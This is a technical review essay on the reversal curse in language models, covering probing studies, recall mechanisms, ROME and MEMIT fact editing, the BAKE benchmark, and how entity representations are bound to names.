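Models also get the answer from a different place when a fact is in the prompt than when it is stored. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) used prompts like "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and a matching version with the name Rocky. Jumle patched vectors from the Pepper version into the Rocky version and measured how far the model's preference moved from "Rocky" to "Pepper". Patching at "Pepper" moved it all the way in the best case, while patching at "dog" in the question did not move it at any layer. In one of the two models, Jumle also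 blocked attention from the answer position to specific words. Blocking "dog" had no effect, while blocking the name in the last few layers removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt.

This follow-up experiment used only seven facts and two small models (1.5 and 2 billion weights). It suggests that a model leaves a fact given in the prompt where it is and retrieves it from there when needed, rather than copying the answer into the state of the word the question is about, as enrichment does with stored facts. Jumle notes that "dog" may still carry a pointer, a marker for where in the prompt to look. The patching couldn't have detected one because the name is in the same place in both versions, so the marker would be the same.

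A marker like that doesn't help when the whole prompt is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", because Cruise's name isn't in it. A pointer that helped with the reversal curse would have to identify Cruise himself.

### What a fair test would need

To look for such a pointer, researchers could invent 2,000 mothers and 2,000 sons, pair them at random and train a model on sentences that always name the son first. The people must be invented because nobody can check that a real fact never appeared in the reverse order in the training data. Random pairing removes clues such as shared surnames. As far as possible, the names should also begin with different tokens and not resemble those of real people. Each mother has exactly one son because an object like "basketball" is linked to many players, so no state could single out one of them.

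The researchers would then give the model a mother's name without her son's, save the vector at the last token of her name and train a probe to find the son. They would hold some pairs back for testing, so the probe would have to produce a vector that they can compare with the vectors of all 2,000 sons. An ordinary classifier wouldn't work because it can only choose among sons from its training set. By chance, the probe would rank the right son first once in 2,000 attempts.

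A failure would mean little by itself, as the chief executives show. The same kind of probe should therefore also try to read the mother's name from her son's state. If it succeeds in that direction and fails in the other, the difference is informative. A second set of pairs, which the model learns in both orders, would show what the probe finds when the model can answer reverse queries. (A probe that looks only for linear structure could still miss a pointer in some other form.)

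If the probe did find the sons, the researchers would have to test whether that information affects the model's answer. They could strengthen the information, or replace one son's with another's, and see whether the corresponding name becomes more likely. Erasing it would be pointless, because the model already fails the reverse query.

A brief search found no study that meets all these conditions. The closest is *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. The training data contained all the facts for half of the families. For the other half, it left out who was whose father or mother, which the models could work out from facts about sons, daughters, husbands and wives. All the models learned their training data perfectly. Some also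 named the missing parents almost without error, while others mostly failed.

To compare a successful model with a failing one, the researchers took the states at the ends of two people's names and calculated a score for each relation,

$$s^{\top} M o$$

where $M$ is a matrix that they fitted so that the score is near 1 if the relation holds and near 0 if it doesn't. On new families, this probe was right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers of the successful model. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns gives a probe for the inverse relation, and the matrices from the successful model passed this test too. In the failing model, accuracy was often near one third. A probe could reach that level from the family name and the relation alone, because each family has three candidates for each relation.

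This looks like a missing link in the failing model, but the probes used only families from the complete half of the data. The models had seen those facts in both directions and could recall all of them. In the failing model, then, the probes found almost nothing even for facts that it knew both ways. It must have stored them in some form that the probes couldn't read, so their failure can't show that a fact learned in one direction leaves no pointer. (Coda-Forno and colleagues used probes as well, but on models trained to predict in both directions.)

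The idea that the object state lacks a pointer is therefore an inference, which nobody seems to have tested by direct measurement. It rests on failed reverse queries and on experiments that edit a fact in the weights and then ask about it from the object. Failed queries don't prove it, because a state can contain an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues showed this with prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then have the model complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, but a linear map applied to its state at the last mention of the subject ("England") gave it 54% of the time.

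In those prompts, though, the true answer was often close behind the false one, and it was among the model's top two predictions a third of the time. Berglund and colleagues compared correct names with random ones and found no such sign of the true answer in the reverse direction. If the object state contains a pointer, the later layers seem not to use it.

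## What happens inside the model when a question starts from the object

Suppose a model has learned who Tom Cruise's mother is only from sentences that begin with Cruise, and it now reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". Transformers have no separate procedure for reverse queries, so the model has to use the same steps as in a forward query: enrich the name, take in the relation, read the enriched state and extract an answer. Researchers have measured these steps almost entirely in forward queries, so parts of this explanation of reverse queries are inferred.

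### The steps of recall, starting from the object

Attention first combines the pieces of Pfeiffer's name, and the early layers add to the object state whatever the weights have stored under that name. This should happen whether she is the subject or the object of the fact, since Kukreja and colleagues found that MLPs enrich even entities unrelated to the question. We can only infer what the layers add at "Pfeiffer". Training teaches a model to predict the words after a name, so the model could store her profession if a training sentence began with her name and later mentioned her profession. Sentences that begin with Cruise do little to train the model to store his name under hers, because his name comes before hers. Even if his name appears again after hers, the model can copy it from earlier in the passage.

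The answer position also has to receive information about the relation. Attention knockout and patching showed this step in forward queries. For failed reverse queries the evidence is indirect and comes from wrong answers, which can still be of the right kind. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned a Llama model on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and asked it who directed "A Journey Through Time". The training documents had always put the director's name, Daphne Barrington, before the title. The model answered "Cora Bellingham", another invented person from the same set. It had processed enough of the question to produce a person's name, but it produced the wrong one.

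Small models may sometimes misread the relation itself. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five open models a sentence about two entities and asked which relation runs from one to the other. The options were the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. Scores were often low and differed a lot between the two directions. But the questions are ambiguous. The answer key gives the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels as "child", while some prompts define "child" as the relation from a parent to a child. The benchmark also tests how models read a sentence, not how they retrieve a stored fact, so it's weak evidence about the reversal curse.

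Next, attention heads read the object state. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) examines this step most directly, by comparing the circuits for a fact and its inverse. A circuit is the set of attention heads and MLPs that a model needs for a particular answer. The facts linked superheroes to the people behind them, and the model could complete them in both directions. The two directions shared about 70% of their components, including the "mover heads", which bring in information specific to the entity in the prompt.

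So when a reverse query succeeds, the model seems to read the entity's state with many of the same components as in a forward query. The paper suggests that the related information may be stored in the same place, but the overlap is weak evidence for that. A whole MLP layer counts as one component, so two separate entries in the same layer would look like one shared entry. Attention heads are also used for many different facts. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, one head belongs to the circuits for the countries of cities, the languages of countries and the birthplaces suggested by people's names. The result also covers only one relation, with a dataset of 100 superheroes.

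In the last step, the heads should extract Cruise's name from Pfeiffer's state. On this account they can't, because no entry added the name to that state. No published study appears to have measured this directly. The main support is Berglund and colleagues' finding that the correct name is no more likely than a random one. Relation heads can still favour names in general, which would explain answers like "Cora Bellingham".

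### Choosing a name from a list

Lin and colleagues also tested prompts that offer possible answers. They used two groups of Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, one with the name always first in training and the other with the description always first. They finetuned six chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on both groups together, then asked open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

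| Order in training | The question gives | The model must supply | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Description | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Name | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Description | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

(The scores for open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response, so a score of a few percent may not include any correct answers.)

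On open questions, the models showed the usual reversal curse. When given answer options, they could reverse the name-first facts, choosing the right name about 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But they couldn't reverse the description-first facts. For the description-first facts, they also failed to pick the right name from a description, although the question followed the training order and they had nearly always answered it correctly without options. Two models with 70 billion weights showed the same pattern.

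Lin and colleagues propose that models start recall from names. If the training documents put names first, the model can recall the description for each name in the list and compare it with the one in the question. If they put descriptions first, the model can't recall the descriptions from the names. It could still start from the description in the question, but it seems not to do so when there are names to start from.

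To check this, they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and listed names, the recalled fact began with a name 82% to 97% of the time for the name-first group and 71% to 89% for the description-first group. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Asked to pick the composer from a list, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed the piece and chose him. The unmodified chat models also tended to begin with a name when tested on 149 real celebrities, all of whom they could identify from a description.

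English sentences about people usually begin with a name, so this may partly reflect how models write, not how they retrieve facts. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked inside two Llama 2 models. For each layer $\ell$, they computed a saliency score for every pair of positions,

$$I_\ell = \left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell} \odot \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

where $A_{h,\ell}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$, $L$ is the model's loss on the prompt, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A score is high if one position attends strongly to another and a small change in that attention would change the loss a lot. They averaged the scores between the answer position and the tokens of each name, did the same for each description, and compared the highest averages.

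In the middle and later layers, names scored clearly higher than descriptions. This held whether the names were in the question or among the options, so closeness to the answer position alone doesn't explain the difference. In the finetuned models, descriptions sometimes scored higher in the first few layers.

The averaging may exaggerate the difference. A description usually has more tokens than a name, so if its information collects at the last token, the average over all its tokens will be low. Saliency also estimates only the effect of a small change. Attention knockout, which would block attention to the names or the descriptions, would be a stronger test.

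More training didn't remove the bias. Lin and colleagues trained on the description-first facts for 20 rounds instead of 3, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed near chance. Adding such questions about other invented people to the training data improved accuracy for those people but not for the original group.

### Recognising an answer without recalling it

Calderon and colleagues raise the main objection to the idea of a missing entry, arguing that a model with the link in only one direction should struggle with reverse questions in any format. Their models recalled fewer answers to reverse questions but had no such trouble when they could choose from a list.

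The drop in recall itself appears reliable. A fact counted as recalled in a given direction only if the model usually answered correctly with each of two wordings. The result also held when the analysis included facts the models had shown no sign of storing, and when it compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

But the researchers sometimes added information to the reverse questions so that each had one right answer. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so they added that Paola Cortellesi directed the film. A model could then recall the film from its director without any link from the festival, so the reverse questions don't test only the backward link.

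The multiple-choice questions are a problem because their options put the subject back into the prompt, which allows a forward lookup. One question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form. Its options include Love and Money, so the model can start from that band and find Paterson among its members.

Lin and colleagues' results support this reply. Options helped only when training had put names first, whereas a link that worked in both directions should help a model recognise the right option whichever way round it had learned the fact. The models can't have relied only on which name and description had appeared together, since each pair appeared together in both the name-first and description-first groups. The description-first group also shows that models don't run every forward lookup available to them, so the reply works only if the lookup starts from the names in the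 list.

Lampinen and colleagues' experiment on the same invented celebrities is closer to a direct test, because the prompt didn't list the four candidate names. They only compared the names' probabilities as continuations of the description, and accuracy was near zero, compared with about 70% in the other study. The two studies used different models and training methods, which may explain part of the gap. The model's strong preference for names it had learned to produce as completions could also hide a weak backward link.

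However, models can't always recognize an answer by recalling it and comparing it with the option. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion weights on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They then asked the models to name the cure or to say whether a given substance was the cure. The models learned to verify the facts first, and for a while they did so well above chance while their recall was near zero.

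Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training data. The models began producing the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new and old answers. A weak stored association may be enough for a model to accept an answer in the prompt but not enough for it to produce that answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every incorrect candidate.

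Recognition is easier than recall for ordinary forward facts too, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a backward link, though it doesn't rule one out. A link from Pfeiffer to Cruise could be too weak for the model to recall Cruise's name but still help it choose the name from a list. Some models probably have such links for facts from Wikipedia, because other documents may state those facts in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues' comparison with random names makes a weak link less likely for the facts they invented.

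The gains from reasoning are similarly ambiguous. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones. Calderon and colleagues think it mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't shown signs of storing. We'd expect the same pattern if a model writes down possible subjects and looks each one up forwards. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) considers two other explanations: that the extra tokens allow more computation, and that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. The second could include naming candidate subjects. If this explains the gains on reverse questions, replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length should remove most of those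 gains.

To distinguish a forward lookup from a real backward link, researchers could repeat Lampinen and colleagues' test using invented facts that the model has seen in only one order and candidate names that have all appeared equally often as completions. If the correct name became more likely than the others without appearing in the prompt, a forward lookup from that name couldn't explain the result.

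The other would adapt Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLPs. Researchers would prompt the model to pick Pfeiffer's son from a list of four men, but prevent it from enriching the men's names. The name "Tom Cruise" would still be recognisable, but its state would contain no facts about his family. If the model normally finds each man's mother and compares her with Pfeiffer, its accuracy should fall to chance. If Pfeiffer's state points to Cruise, the model only has to match that pointer to a name in the list, so it should still do well. The main difficulty would be removing the family facts without making the names unrecognisable, since early layers contribute both to recognising names and to adding those facts.

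### When the readout is missing

A query can also fail when the entity's state is fine. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) finetuned small models on sentences like "The capital of X is Y", where X was an invented country. Their main model, Pythia-410M, then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but it never gave the right answer when the prompt was "- Capital of X:". Four times as much training made no difference, but ending the second prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy to 94.8%.

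Jang and colleagues looked for where the failing prompt went wrong by replacing its vectors one at a time in the first quarter of the network.

| What the researchers changed in the failing prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| State at the country's name | 0% |
| Answer-position state, from the working prompt about the same country | 96.3% |
| Answer-position state, from the working prompt about another country | 95.1% |
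| Answer-position state, from a prompt about a country's currency | 94.6% |
| Answer-position state, replaced with a random vector | 0% |

(The figures for the answer position are from layer 4 of 24.)

The fourth row is the most informative because the inserted state came from a prompt about another country, so it couldn't have supplied the right capital. The answer must have come from the country's name in the failing prompt. The state at that name was already good enough for the lookup, which would explain why replacing it didn't help. The fault was at the answer position, whose state didn't trigger the rest of the retrieval. Putting that state into the working prompt cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

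A single direction in the model's internal space accounts for much of the effect. The researchers found it by averaging the difference between the model's states at the answer position for prompts ending in "is" and for the same prompts ending in a colon. These prompts used the neutral word "value" in place of "capital". Adding the direction to the failing prompt's state raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%.

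All of these queries run forwards, from country to capital, so the experiments don't show why reverse queries fail. They do show that a failed query doesn't prove that the entry is missing. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" might fail because Pfeiffer's state has no pointer to Cruise, because the answer position is in the wrong state to use one, or for both reasons. The readout problem also varies between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained in the same way, answered 60.3% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly without any patch.

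A missing readout probably can't explain the whole reversal curse, because models can learn a readout from other facts. After Jang and colleagues trained the model on other capitals in five different wordings, it correctly answered 97.7% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts about new countries, even though its training data mentioned those countries only in ordinary sentences and never used that exact wording. Earlier training on currencies worked almost as well. Even when the training data stated only 10 of the 1,000 new facts in the extra wordings, accuracy on the other facts rose from 0% to 12.2%, and with 50 facts it rose to 38.1%.

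Berglund and colleagues' models had comparable help, because two of their three groups of facts gave practice at producing a name after a description. The models still almost never produced the names of people whose names had always come first, and neither did Lin and colleagues' models. If only the readout were missing, this practice should have produced at least some correct reverse answers. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that the entry is missing too.

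Jang and colleagues' method could test whether a reverse query fails because the model lacks the entry or only the readout. Researchers would take a failed reverse query and replace the state at its answer position with the state from a reverse query about someone else that the same model answers correctly. The replacement would have to come from an early layer, before the other person's answer has reached that position. If the model then gave the right name for the failed query, the object state must already have been enough to identify the subject, and only the readout was missing. If the patch failed here but worked between two differently worded queries about facts the model can recall from the object, a missing entry would be the likelier explanation. Both states come from one model, so the test avoids the risk that two finetuned copies encode things differently. Nobody appears to have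 published such a test on a failed reverse query.

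## Editing a fact from the subject side and asking from the object side

GPT-2 XL can complete both "The capital of Canada is" and "Ottawa is the capital of". If both answers depend on one entry in the model's weights, changing that entry should change both. If each answer has its own entry, researchers should be able to overwrite the first without changing the second. Editing the weights therefore causally tests whether a model stores the two directions of a fact together.

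### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their conclusions from causal tracing. ROME changes the output matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP so that it returns a new value for the subject's key. For example, a researcher might use it to make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris.

The researcher first needs the key. They run the model on several short random texts that each end with "Space Needle", record the activations of the MLP's neurons at the last token of the name (in layer 18 of 48), and average them:

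$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $x_j$ is a random text and $s$ is the subject's name. Averaging over the texts makes the key depend less on the words before the name. The key does not depend on the relation or the object.

The next step is to find a value. The researcher replaces the MLP's output at the same position with a trial vector $z$ and improves $z$ by gradient descent, without touching the weights. Leaving out a scaling factor, the quantity to minimise is

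$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $o_*$ is the new object ("Paris") and $p$ is a prompt that asks for the Space Needle's location. The first term favours vectors that make the model predict "Paris". The second measures how much $z$ changes the model's continuations of $p'$, which is "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. The best vector becomes the new value $v_*$.

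The last step writes the pair into the weights. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the matrix already stores and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. They want a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but satisfies $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives

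$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, so

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The change to $W$ is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to scale, from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text because the keys stored during training are not known.

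To see what $C$ does, take any other key $k$ and calculate how much the edit changes the matrix's output for it:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the subject's own key. Suppose keys have two entries and the subject's key is $(1,1)$. Suppose also that the first entry is usually large in ordinary text and the second is small, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An unrelated key $(1,0)$ receives about 1% of the edit, compared with 50% if the update ignored $C$. The covariance term makes the edit depend mostly on what is unusual about the subject's key, which protects other facts.

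It also makes the edit unlikely to affect a prompt that names only the object. Any overlap between the keys for "Paris" and "Space Needle" would mainly promote "Paris" again, just as Pfeiffer's key promoted her own name in the linear memory example.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit: "Associations edited by ROME are directional". Changing both directions takes two edits. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and can insert thousands of facts at once, but it also takes its keys from the last token of the subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that MEMIT has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

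In the forward direction, a ROME edit carries over to prompts other than the one used to make it. Across 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. After an edit that changed Liberty Island's location to Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond.

### Prompts that leave out the subject

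*But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022) is an early informal test of ROME edits from the object side. Thibodeau edited a model to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model wrote as if the tower were there whenever the prompt named it. When a prompt was about Rome but didn't name the tower, the model brought up the Colosseum. When a prompt was about Paris, the model still placed the Eiffel Tower there. Thibodeau tested many other edits from the object side and always got the same result.

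*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) gives a cleaner example. An edit to GPT-2 XL changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome. When prompted for the capital of Canada, the model then gave Rome, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In a larger test on capitals and countries, the editing method ROME made the requested change 96% to 100% of the time in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B, but the reversed fact changed much less often.

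The fact about Ottawa surely appeared in both orders in GPT-2 XL's training data, so it isn't a case of the reversal curse. This makes it a better test of shared storage, because the model could already answer the reverse query and the edit could have changed that answer.

### The BAKE benchmark

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured the effect on a larger scale with the benchmark BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing). They built each edit from two true facts with the same relation. For example, they combined (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England) into the false fact that Paris is the capital of England. The forward query is "Paris is the capital of", which the edited model should complete with "England". The reverse query is "What is the capital of England?", which it should now answer with "Paris".

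The main dataset has 4,694 such edits across 25 relations, each of which has only one answer when reversed. A second dataset has 3,184 edits across 20 relations that can have several answers when reversed (Kafka, for example, wrote many books), so for these Xu and colleagues asked only yes-or-no questions.

They kept an edit only if the unedited model answered the reverse query with the true answer ("London") and not the false one ("Paris"). Every unedited model therefore scores zero, so any success must come from the edit. The filter also makes the test demanding, because "Paris" has to overtake an answer the model already gives.

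Xu and colleagues tested nine editors on six models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, making one edit at a time. For Qwen-3, they report results for seven of the nine editors. The table gives the results for Llama-3 8B on the main dataset.

| Editor | How it makes the edit | Forward query | Reverse query | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | Trains one layer on the new fact | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
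| MEND | Uses a second network to turn gradients into weight changes | 84.36% | 0.52% | 7.33% |
| ROME | Writes a new value for the subject's key | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | Spreads such a change over several layers | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| RECT | Limits the weight changes to protect other abilities | 98.88% | 0.27% | 38.86% |
| AlphaEdit | Restricts changes to directions that barely affect stored facts | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
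| GRACE | Replaces internal vectors with entries from a codebook | 98.18% | 3.89% | 40.34% |
| WISE | Adds a separate memory with its own weights | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| IKE | Puts the new fact in the prompt, with worked examples | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

The first six editors change the model's weights and almost always fail on the reverse query. Their best result on any of the six models was 3.56%, for ROME on GPT-2 XL. IKE, which doesn't change the weights, scored between 36% and 54%.

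IKE's score shows that the reverse questions themselves aren't the obstacle, since the same model can answer about half of them when the new fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues' models reversed nearly all the facts in their prompts, but those facts were invented, while BAKE's new facts conflict with ones the model has already learned. When Xu and colleagues examined 1,000 of IKE's outputs on Llama-3 8B, most of the failures were returns to the original fact. For example, they edited the model to make Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". Both ROME and IKE succeeded on the forward query, but on the reverse one the model still named the real songwriter, Ed Cobb.

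### Changes too small to alter the answer

A score near zero could hide a weak reverse link. An edit might make "Paris" somewhat more likely as the capital of England without lifting it above "London". Xu and colleagues therefore compared the average log probability of each answer before and after editing. (A log probability is at most zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.)

On Llama-3 8B, most editors left the probability of the new reverse answer unchanged or lowered it, though IKE raised it. The old answer's probability barely fell with any editor. These averages could hide gains on a few facts, but reverse scores below 1% make many large gains unlikely. The results agree with Berglund and colleagues' comparison of correct and random names after finetuning. They are also what we'd expect if the editor had written an entry from Paris to England but none from England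 to Paris.

The result for the old answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because "London" comes from the fact about London, which nobody edited. The Paris fact originally linked Paris to France. If both directions of that fact shared an entry, the edit should make "Paris" less likely as the capital of *France*. BAKE's reverse questions don't test this, but the Ottawa example does, and the old reverse fact survived there.

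### Why yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence

After a ROME edit, Llama-3 8B answered yes 35% of the time when asked "Whether the capital of England is Paris?", although it almost never produced "Paris" by itself. The model may not be retrieving the fact in reverse, because the question contains the subject's name. The key that ROME edited can form at "Paris", so the model can answer by a forward lookup, as it probably does when it chooses a name from a list.

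The scoring is also one-sided, because the correct answer after an edit is always yes. An editor that made the model answer yes to every question would score 100%. To rule this out, the benchmark would need matching questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether the capital of England is Madrid.

Naming an edited subject can also affect unrelated text. Thibodeau describes an edit from another project that changed the Louvre's location to Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the edited model continued with "Rome". If the subject's name can make the model output the new object in an unrelated sentence, it might also make the model answer "yes" without computing how the subject and object are related.

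The same edit succeeded on 98.69% of forward queries. The gap remained when Xu and colleagues edited 902 definitions of concepts instead of facts about entities. With ROME on Llama-3 8B, the forward score was 98.08% and the yes-or-no score 36.58%.

### How far an edit resembles training

Some of these failures have nothing to do with reversal. Thibodeau edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked for her mother tongue with a prompt that identified her by one of her films. The model still answered "French". The question still goes forwards, from person to language, but the prompt doesn't contain her name and so doesn't produce the key that ROME edited. A reverse query also omits the subject's name, so part of its failure may come from how narrowly the edit applies. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*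 (2026), an edit fitted to one key can fail on the reverse query even in diffusion models, which can fill in words in any order.

An edit may also override an old fact without erasing it. ROME changes only one layer. If both directions shared an entry in a different layer, the edit could outweigh that entry on forward queries but not on reverse ones. The model would then behave exactly as it did with Ottawa, even though the two directions were stored together.

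A successful edit doesn't prove where the model stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues point out that changing a model's behaviour at some component doesn't show that the change had to be made there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example where the best possible edits at randomly chosen places worked as well as training the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

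A one-site edit can carry over to the reverse fact, though, which suggests that BAKE's results depend on the models as well as the editors. Kim and colleagues edited the small models they had trained on invented families. In each test, they changed the name of one person's husband by training only the output matrix of a single MLP, then asked who the new husband's wife was and how he and the children were related. Nearly all edits succeeded in the forward direction. The edits also carried over to the related facts in the models that could work out missing parents, but almost never in the models that couldn't.

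These families are a favourable case because members share a middle and last name, so the keys at the ends of two relatives' names probably overlap more than those for Cruise and Pfeiffer. The models had also seen the edited families' relations in both directions. But the models in which the edits failed to carry over had both advantages too, so these are not enough by themselves. How a model represents the relations also seems to matter. Across models, the accuracy of the best probe for two-way relations explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over. Nobody has shown that large pretrained models have representations of this kind, and BAKE's scores give little sign of them.

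ROME's artificial way of writing facts into a model can't fully explain the failures in BAKE. FT uses ordinary gradient descent, though only on one layer, and its reverse score on Llama-3 8B was 0.26%. Berglund and colleagues finetuned their models on whole documents and found the same one-way result. These experiments show that training on a forward statement doesn't create a usable reverse answer, but they don't show how a model stores a fact it has learned in both orders.

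To find out, researchers could teach a model invented facts in both orders, then continue ordinary training on sentences that change each fact in only one order. If the old answers disappeared in both directions, the two directions would probably share something. If the old reverse answers survived, separate entries would be the likelier explanation. But Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both old and new answers after learning replacements, so ordinary training can also leave an old fact in place.

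## One entity as input and as output

Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes a model better at producing Pfeiffer's name but has no effect on what it does when it reads her name. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a transformer represents an entity in one way when it reads the name and in another way when it predicts the name, and that ordinary training doesn't connect the two representations. If so, the model learns to link Cruise to the representation it uses when predicting Pfeiffer's name. The reverse query starts from the representation it uses when reading her name, which the training hasn't linked to Cruise.

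The title refers to the long-standing question in cognitive science of how a mind combines separately processed features, such as an object's colour and shape, into one thing. Wang and Sun think transformers have trouble with a similar task for two reasons. One is inconsistency, the mismatch between an entity's roles as input and as output. The other is entanglement, where changing the representation of one entity also changes those of others.

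### Why a shared vector could help

A small example shows why the mismatch would matter. In the earlier memory example, the names had fixed vectors and the facts were in a matrix. Suppose instead that training can adjust the names' vectors, and that each person has one vector for both roles. Let "mother" turn a vector by 90 degrees and "son" turn it back:

$$R_{\text{mother}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{\text{son}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

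The model could learn these two matrices from other families, whose facts it has seen in both directions. Training on the forward fact about Cruise then moves his vector and Pfeiffer's until $R_{\text{mother}}\, e_{\text{Cruise}} = e_{\text{Pfeiffer}}$, for example with $e_{\text{Cruise}} = (1,0)$ and $e_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = (0,1)$. The reverse query now works too, although the model never trained on it:

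$$R_{\text{son}}\, e_{\text{Pfeiffer}} = (1,0) = e_{\text{Cruise}}$$

If Pfeiffer has separate input and output vectors, forward training moves only the output vector to $(0,1)$. Her input vector stays where it was, say at $(0.6, -0.8)$. Rotating that vector back gives $(-0.8, -0.6)$, which is unrelated to Cruise.

(The example only works for one-to-one relations. Two brothers would have to share a vector, because turning their mother's vector back gives a single result.)

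### From single vectors to two-token names

Wang and Sun first gave each entity a single learned embedding, so the model didn't have to assemble a name from pieces. They then tested whether the model could answer reverse queries about facts it had seen in only one direction. Standard transformers learned to do this, with mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.975. A score of 0.81 means the right entity ranked first in at least 62% of the tests, because it scores at most one half when it ranks lower.

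This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues' proof that the reverse fails even when each token has a single vector for both roles. However, their proof assumes that those vectors stay fixed and that training changes only the weights between them. In the example, learning the forward fact moved Pfeiffer's vector to a useful place, which can't happen when the vectors are fixed. In their experiments, a 24-layer model also failed on the reverse, perhaps because 140 pairs in both orders were too few for it to learn a general rule.

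Wang and Sun then gave the entities two-token names, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. It stayed there at every model depth they tried, whether or not the models used the same matrix for input and output tokens.

Tied embeddings don't help here because they use the same input and output vector for each token, not each person. Tom Cruise shares the token "Tom" with Tom Hanks and many others, so that token's vector doesn't represent him as input or as output.

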